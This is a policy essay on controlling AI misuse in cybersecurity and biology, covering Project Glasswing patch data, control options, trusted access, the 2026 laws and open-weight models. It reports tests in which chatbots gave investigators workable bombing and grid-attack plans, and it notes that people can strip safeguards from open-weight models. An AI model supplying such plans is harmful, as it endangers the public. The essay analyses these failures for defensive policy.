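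DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Many accounts of the final still give 77% and 61%, the figures in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Those percentages use the same numbers of flaws found and patched, but are based on an original count of 70 planted flaws, which the organisers later corrected to 63.

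The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, so writing repairs was not much of an obstacle. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

These results combine seven systems, so a defender who used only one would probably find fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The larger limitation is that the contest only required systems to submit working patches, and nobody had to install them.

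Jen Roberts, an official at the health research agency that helped fund the contest, said that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch their software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. That is more than 15,000 times the 45 minutes the contest's systems took to write a patch. Reducing the 45 minutes to one would make no noticeable difference to how long a hospital takes to patch its software.

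### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing tested the idea of a head start with real software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to companies and other organisations that maintain important software, but did not release the model to the public.

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

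Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table gives the totals for Anthropic's open-source work as of 2 November 2026, from its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
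| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not measured |

Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. This low rate somewhat overstates the problem, because many reports were recent and some maintainers issue fixes without announcing them. Still, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch in the spring, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Reviewing the findings also takes time, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

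Companies that repair their own code appear to move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it with a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Unpaid maintainers handling reports from strangers do a different job from employees fixing their company's product, so the open-source figures are a poor guide to what the partners achieved. The partners' results may be the most important part of the project, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software.

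Critics doubt that the findings are as valuable as their number suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Its count of 217 fixes is also too low, because it includes only the findings that Anthropic's records mark as "fixed", whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair.

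It is also unclear why attackers exploited only two of the flaws. The other 440 may have been of little use to them, as VulnCheck suspects, or defenders may have fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Of 34 published reports to curl, a program that much other software uses to transfer data, the maintainers rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic's 94% accuracy figure is compatible with this, because it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed (about 17% of the total) and includes real bugs that a maintainer may see no reason to fix. Each rejected report still takes hours that a maintainer could have spent on a serious flaw.

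In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust its data while releasing few details, and that almost none of the flaws had been repaired yet. Anthropic now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. This makes the open-source record more trustworthy, but the fingerprints don't cover what the partners found.

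Glasswing is therefore good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, and fairly good evidence that well-staffed companies can fix them. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts think repair is still the bottleneck.

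### Organisations that are slow to update

A patch for Firefox reaches most users automatically, but a factory's control software or a clinic's booking system may stay unpatched until a busy employee installs the update. Murphy and Stone call the slowest adopters "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly. The study cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

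Even the 32% would not be safe in the earlier example. A defender who installed the fix in 14 days instead of 30 would be protected after 20 days, but the attacker would be ready after 10.

Murphy and Stone attribute this neglect to a limited supply of skilled attackers rather than to stupidity. Because of that limit, many weak organisations were never worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small dental practice has a 10% chance of earning $20,000, so the expected return is $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, a rational criminal leaves the practice alone. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the practice's computers are no weaker than before.

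The best objection to the optimistic argument is that it describes what defenders could do with AI, and many of them won't do it. Google can search its software for flaws and repair them within days. But companies that lag in security tend to spend more on it only after a successful attack, and much of the harm falls on customers whose data is lost, so the companies have less reason to prevent it.

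AI could help these organisations too. Lohn notes that the standard American guidance on securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages, and that much of the work is tedious rather than difficult. An AI system that did this work reliably would help a dental practice more than Google, which already employs experts. But somebody has to buy the system, give it access and accept the risk that an update breaks something. Murphy and Stone expect the extra investment to come, but probably only after substantial damage. Software suppliers could avoid some of that delay by installing updates automatically, so that customers would not have to decide anything.

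### Why biology may differ

A software company can copy a finished patch to a billion machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, and then a factory has to make each dose and a nurse has to inject it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, designing a vaccine took far less time than testing and distributing one. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine, by Pfizer and BioNTech, outside a trial on 8 December, almost eleven months after the genome was published. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

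Design was already quick, so an AI system that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only days, whereas faster trials and factories would have saved months. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic, and it doesn't include making and delivering billions of doses.

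Detection and protective equipment therefore matter more in biology than a cure that works like a software patch. If infections double every five days, an outbreak grows 16-fold in 20 days and 64-fold in 30. If doctors or sewage tests detect it after 20 days rather than 30, a quarter as many people are infected when the response begins.

Well-fitting respirators and better ventilation work against many airborne diseases, so nobody has to identify the pathogen first. But they protect people only if they are already in place. Many hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020, when every country wanted them at once. Chemical attacks leave even less time, since a nerve agent can kill within minutes. A government cannot develop a defence in that time, so it needs to have trained crews, antidotes and protective suits ready beforehand.

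Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds that offence has the advantage. These delays are a good reason to expect that result once a capable attacker has released a pathogen, but they don't show that attackers have the advantage from the start. Attackers in biology also have to do slow physical work, and most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue for defences at the steps before release, such as screening DNA orders, which work wherever the attacker got the information.

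That argument is persuasive for attackers who need to buy their materials, but much weaker for a state laboratory that already has them. Relying on it is also riskier in biology than in computing, because a pandemic can do so much more harm than a cyberattack. Resilience is a good policy in both fields, but in biology it is a poor reason to give up early limits on access.

### Which measurements would show who is gaining

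The number of flaws AI finds is a bad measure of whether defence is keeping pace with attack, because defenders and attackers both find more as models improve. Spending is little better as a measure. Lohn notes that estimates of what attacks cost vary by a factor of a million, although some people take heavy spending on defence as a sign that attackers have the advantage.

More useful measurements compare the two sides' speed or look at the harm that gets through.

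| Measurement | Defence is gaining if | Defence is losing if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to install a serious fix, compared with the time attackers take to exploit the flaw | Most organisations finish first, including slow ones | Attackers increasingly finish first |
| Confirmed serious flaws still waiting for a fix | The backlog shrinks although searching continues | Flaws arrive faster than maintainers can repair them |
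| Cost of breaking into comparable test networks, with the newest AI on both sides | The cost rises from one generation of models to the next | The cost falls |
| Losses from attacks, counted separately for large and small organisations | Losses fall in both groups | Small organisations lose more, even if large ones lose less |
| Time from the first infection in an outbreak to its detection, and then to protection for most people | Both times fall | New threats spread faster than either time improves |

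No published data series covers all of these. On cyberattacks, the signs in late 2026 were mixed. Attacks on newly found flaws had not surged, which suggests that defenders were keeping pace with them. But attacks in Britain through familiar weaknesses had risen, as one would expect if the weak point were installing fixes.

Averages can hide this problem. If 90% of organisations install a fix in two days and the rest take 300, the average is about 32 days, which fits neither group. A regulator should ask how long the slowest tenth take. Many software suppliers could help provide that figure, because their products report which version each customer is running. Publishing the figures by industry, without naming customers, would show whether the flaws that Glasswing and similar projects find are fixed in hospitals and schools as well as at technology companies.

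## How to choose controls and check that they work

Patching figures show how well organisations protect themselves, but developers and regulators also have to decide what to do about the models. The table lists the main controls by what each one acts on.

| Control | Acts on | Who runs it | Cost to legitimate users | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and staged release | The model's capability | The developer, sometimes with government testers | They wait for useful abilities, or never get them | Tests miss a dangerous ability and the public gets it without extra safeguards |
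| Refusals and filters | Requests | The developer, or a company that runs the model for others | Wrongly refused questions, mostly in fields such as virology and security | The model gives a plotter a usable plan |
| Trusted access | Identity and purpose | The developer | Paperwork, delay and less privacy, and exclusion for people with no institution behind them | An approved user is an attacker, or lets one use the account |
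| DNA order screening | Materials | Companies that make synthetic DNA | Delayed orders and questions about their research | A supplier fills a dangerous order |
| Investigation and criminal law | People | Police, prosecutors and intelligence services | Surveillance, and sometimes false suspicion | The police have the clues but act too late, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo |

Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. A refusal comes from the model's training, while a filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them.

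The controls cover different attacks. DNA screening does not help against a bomb or a computer intrusion. Criminal law covers every kind of attack, but it often takes effect only after somebody has made a mistake that the police notice.

Most plans therefore combine several controls, but planners can easily overestimate how well the combination works. A second control adds most when it stops the people the first one misses. Suppose a filter stops 80% of would-be biological attackers and DNA screening stops 90%. If the two work independently, only 2% get past both. But suppose 80 of every 100 attackers are novices and 20 are trained scientists. The filter stops all the novices and none of the scientists, while screening stops all the novices and half the scientists. Each control has the same overall success rate as before, yet 10% of attackers now get past both, five times as many.

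### Testing the controls

Refusals are the easiest control to test, because a tester only has to prompt the model. On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published the results of a test of this kind. Its investigators had obtained workable attack plans from four chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). A month earlier, CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

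These tests show that refusals often fail. They had no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift. The failures are still worrying because terrorist groups use these tools. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago.

Both tests covered terrorism in general, whereas developers have built their strongest filters for biology. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire experts in terrorism. The hiring advice is good, since guns and bombs account for most attacks. Equally strict filters would be harder to justify, because far more people have innocent questions about firearms or power stations than about altering viruses, and the possible harm is smaller.

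To judge a filter, a regulator needs to know both the share of harmful requests it lets through and the share of harmless ones it blocks, because a company can improve either number by making the other worse.

Monitoring is harder to test because nobody knows how many attackers it missed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse described in its September report, but this is not evidence that few cases went undetected.

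Planted tests can help a company estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses. Suppose a company hires outsiders to run 200 realistic misuse attempts without warning its monitoring staff, who catch 150 of them, or 75%. If the staff also caught 30 real cases that year, there were probably about 40 real cases in total. This estimate assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers. Skilled attackers are presumably harder to catch, so 40 is more likely to be too low than too high.

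A drop in total harm would be the best sign of success, but harm can rise even when controls work. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, including a great deal of fraud. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts, and the median expert expected losses of $35 billion in 2028 if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly. If a government introduced new controls in 2027 and losses came to $42 billion in 2028, they would have doubled in three years. That would be disappointing if AI had progressed slowly but encouraging if it had progressed rapidly. Officials should therefore choose what to compare losses with before the figures come in.

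### How trusted access works

Trusted access is the usual way to keep a dangerous ability available to the people who need it for good purposes. A sound programme has roughly six steps:

1. The developer decides which abilities to restrict. Everything else stays open to all users.
2. An applicant states who they are, where they work and what they want to do.
3. The developer checks this, for example by confirming with the employer that the person and the project exist. For biology it should also ask who oversees safety in the laboratory.
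4. The developer opens the restricted ability to named people for a fixed period.
5. It monitors whether their use fits the project they described.
6. It renews the approval, changes it or withdraws it.

Suppose a microbiologist at a university wants help with a vaccine. She can already use the model to write code and summarise papers. Once the university has confirmed her post and her project, the developer lifts the filter on questions about the virus she studies. If questions about an unrelated toxin start coming from her account, the developer asks her why, because she may have a new project or somebody else may be using her account.

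The leading developers run programmes of this kind in both biology and cybersecurity.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the developer has to establish | What opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Organisations doing biomedical research | That the organisation and its research are genuine | Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions |
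| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Companies and other organisations that maintain important software | That attacks on their software would affect many people | Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Approved security users | That the user does defensive work | A more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals had to prove their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of a whole team. Checking a team takes less work than checking each member, but the developer then depends on the employer to know its staff.

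Biology and cybersecurity need somewhat different checks. Dangerous biological work usually requires a laboratory, so an institution can vouch for both the person and the premises. Many good security researchers work alone from home, so a rule requiring an institution would exclude them. Checks on these researchers can instead rely on their record of reporting flaws, although such a record can be misleading, as with the extortionist who claimed to have earned rewards from two of their own victims.

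A developer also has a conflict of interest when it decides whom to trust, because approved users are often paying customers. It may be too generous to a large company and too quick to refuse a student whose application would take an hour to check. A scientist who uses models from several companies may have to apply to each one separately. An independent body could check applicants once for all the companies and hear appeals, but its mistakes would affect access to every model.

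### What the law requires in December 2026

Four recent instruments bear directly on misuse. They differ in whether capability, intent or harm brings them into effect.

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is, but signing the code is optional | Capability, with computing power as a stand-in. Serious harm triggers incident reports |
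| California's SB 53 | Yes | Computing power and company revenue. Certain harms and dangerous events trigger incident reports |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | No | Capability in cybersecurity. Its criminal-law provisions concern people who commit crimes, usually with intent |
| White House Accord of September 29, 2026 | No | None of the three. It applies to companies that signed it |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies that make such models must assess and reduce the risks, and the EU's code of practice describes how they can do so. Companies that sign the code agree to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

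The Act reaches companies outside Europe if they offer their models there. Since August 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This makes the EU's rule the strongest of the four on paper. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt it will be as strong in practice, because industry helps write the standards and the authorities may lack money and technical staff. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, an assumption that fits a medical device better than an AI agent that can use new tools.

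California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

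SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but cyberattacks by a model count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In several of the most serious intrusions that Anthropic reported, a person directed every step, so attacks like these could fall outside the definition however much damage they did.

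President Trump's executive order applies to AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test and set the level at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as August 1, 2026. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

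The order also includes defensive measures. According to a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the Treasury and industry will use a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. The summary also promises better security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the slowest organisations to update their software.

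Another part concerns criminals who use AI to break into systems or steal data. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it draws attention to existing laws that apply in these cases, such as the wire fraud law. Prosecutors can use these laws without waiting for a new AI offence.

The secrecy of the test is a weakness. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials may be able to widen or narrow the review without public notice. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish the framework for reviewing models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models for them. That is a much weaker reason to hide who gets early access or what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

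The order's other gap is in biology. Its threshold depends on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not be a covered model.

**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and several AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to audit against. A regulator should check what those standards require on misuse, because an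 auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety team will not find out whether its filters work.

Governments can also use older powers such as export controls. On June 12, 2026, the US government used them to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. Nationality is a poor indicator of intent, because a rule based on it would block a British vaccine researcher but not an American planning an attack.

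The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed two days before that directive. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The directive didn't count as such a restriction because it came after the release. Some forecasters thought governments would keep regulating how people use models rather than stop their publication. That is a reasonable reading of the American rules, but a less reasonable one of Article 93.

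### Open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, a recall order can't retrieve their copy. They can also remove its safeguards, so filters, trusted access and bans stop working, but DNA screening and criminal law still apply.

Open-weight models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Researchers can examine how the model works, and a small firm can adapt it without asking permission. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from a European think tank, credits such models with widening access and speeding up research. The models also serve competent outsiders whom a trusted-access programme would turn away.

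The danger an open-weight model adds depends on how far it trails the closed models that attackers might otherwise use. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the performance gap at about 15% in March 2026 and described it as continuing to narrow. Estimates of the lag in time from 2026 range from 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. China's enthusiasm for open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

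The gap in months is more useful to a regulator, because it shows how long restrictions on closed models can protect the public. Suppose a closed model crosses a biological threshold in January and open-weight models trail by 6 to 10 months. An attacker could have the same ability, without safeguards, between July and November, so the regulator would need other defenses in place by July. A delay of at least six months is enough time to improve DNA screening but not to rebuild a country's hospitals.

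Banning the release of all strong open-weight models, as some people propose for this reason, would greatly hurt researchers and small companies. It makes little sense for models that add nothing dangerous to what people can already download. The case for holding back a model is much stronger when it would be the first to give everyone a seriously dangerous ability, because a release can't be undone, while a mistaken delay only means losing a few months of benefits.

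*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a middle course with tiers of openness. A developer would have to assess the risks and demonstrate safety before moving a model to a more open tier. The report found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly, so each developer currently decides for itself.

This is the best general approach, provided that the tests assume an attacker will remove the safeguards. If a developer tests an open-weight model only in its finished form, with its refusals intact, the tests miss the version an attacker would use. Removing hazardous material from the training data is a more durable protection than training the model to refuse, but AISI's work on protein models suggests that further training may undo even that.

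### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a model with strong cyber ability and uncertain biological ability, and has to choose controls for each. The model broke into a hardened practice network in every run. In biology, it beats experts on written questions, but nobody has tested whether it helps a novice in the laboratory.

**Cybersecurity.** The company knows that the ability is real and that defenders want it as much as attackers do. It therefore stages the release, giving organisations that maintain important software a 60-day head start. It offers the model for federal review during the same 60 days, so the review adds no delay.

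The public then gets a version that writes and repairs code but refuses to attack systems. Security professionals can apply for a more permissive version. The company promises to review these limits once an open-weight model reaches the same level, because the limits would then mostly inconvenience defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, and this promise is an answer for one ability.

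**Biology.** Here the company has to act without knowing whether the model gives attackers substantial help. It puts the chance at 20%. If the model does, releasing it without a filter would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion by half a percentage point, an expected loss of $5 billion a year.

A filter would prevent only 60% of this loss, because some attackers would get past it or go elsewhere. It would also block 6,000 legitimate scientists, at a cost of $20,000 each. Trusted access would let 5,000 of them through, at $500 per check, but an occasional attacker would also pass the check, so the share of the loss prevented would fall to 55%.

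| | Filter alone | Filter with trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented each year | $600 million | $550 million |
| Yearly cost to scientists and for checks | $120 million | $22.5 million |
| Net benefit | $480 million | $527.5 million |
| Worthwhile if the chance of substantial help is above | 4% | About 0.8% |

The company chooses the filter with trusted access, and the best reason is in the last row. Nobody can say with much confidence that the chance is 20% rather than 10%, but this would still be the right choice if the chance were only 1%. A filter alone would stop being worthwhile below 4%. Trusted access spares most of the people who would suffer from a mistake, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

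All of these numbers are invented, and the $5 billion matters most. If it were $50 million, neither option would be worthwhile even at 20%.

The company also pays for a laboratory trial with novices and sets a date to reconsider the filter. It keeps the model's files private, although an open release after a few months might have been justified if cyber ability were the only concern. The company can remove an unnecessary filter in an afternoon, but it could never take back released files if the trial found a large uplift.

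### Checking the plan against a pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, applies this exercise to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors at Harvard and elsewhere examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that a real attack could prove wrong.

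Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he expects the model behind a major event to be either a closed one with poor safeguards or an open-weight one. The paper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is similar to the threshold in SB 53.

The company in the example can use the paper's three groups to look for holes in its plan.

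| Who might make the mistake | What the plan does about it | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer overestimates its safeguards | Outsiders test the filter and the monitoring before release | An ability that appears only when somebody adds better tools later |
| A distributor gives access to people nobody has checked | Approval applies to named people and expires | Other developers' open-weight models |
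| A government doesn't know about the danger, or knows and is slow to act | The company takes part in the federal review and reports serious cases to the police | The review's threshold covers only cyber ability, and the police may not be ready |

The plan works best against the poorly safeguarded closed model Casper describes, provided the model is the company's own. It does almost nothing about another developer's open-weight model. The company can't close that gap, but a government can reduce it through DNA screening, faster patching and police who can act on a warning. A legislator who relied entirely on the best-behaved developers would address only half of what Casper expects.

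The predictions will be hard to score. If an attack doesn't happen the way the paper predicted, that alone doesn't show the prediction was unreasonable. Good controls may also make a prediction fail. If governments read the paper and fix the weakness most likely to be exploited, the first major attack will probably come through a different one.

The predictions are more useful before an attack, when people can use each one to ask a question about a plan. Casper hopes that the paper will help prevent the first event or, failing that, make the discussion afterwards better informed. The second aim matters because governments under pressure may choose badly. Breaking Defense predicts that a major attack could bring unpredictable, heavy-handed rules, such as compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. Some of these rules might be justified, but legislators can judge them much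 better before an attack than in the week after it.
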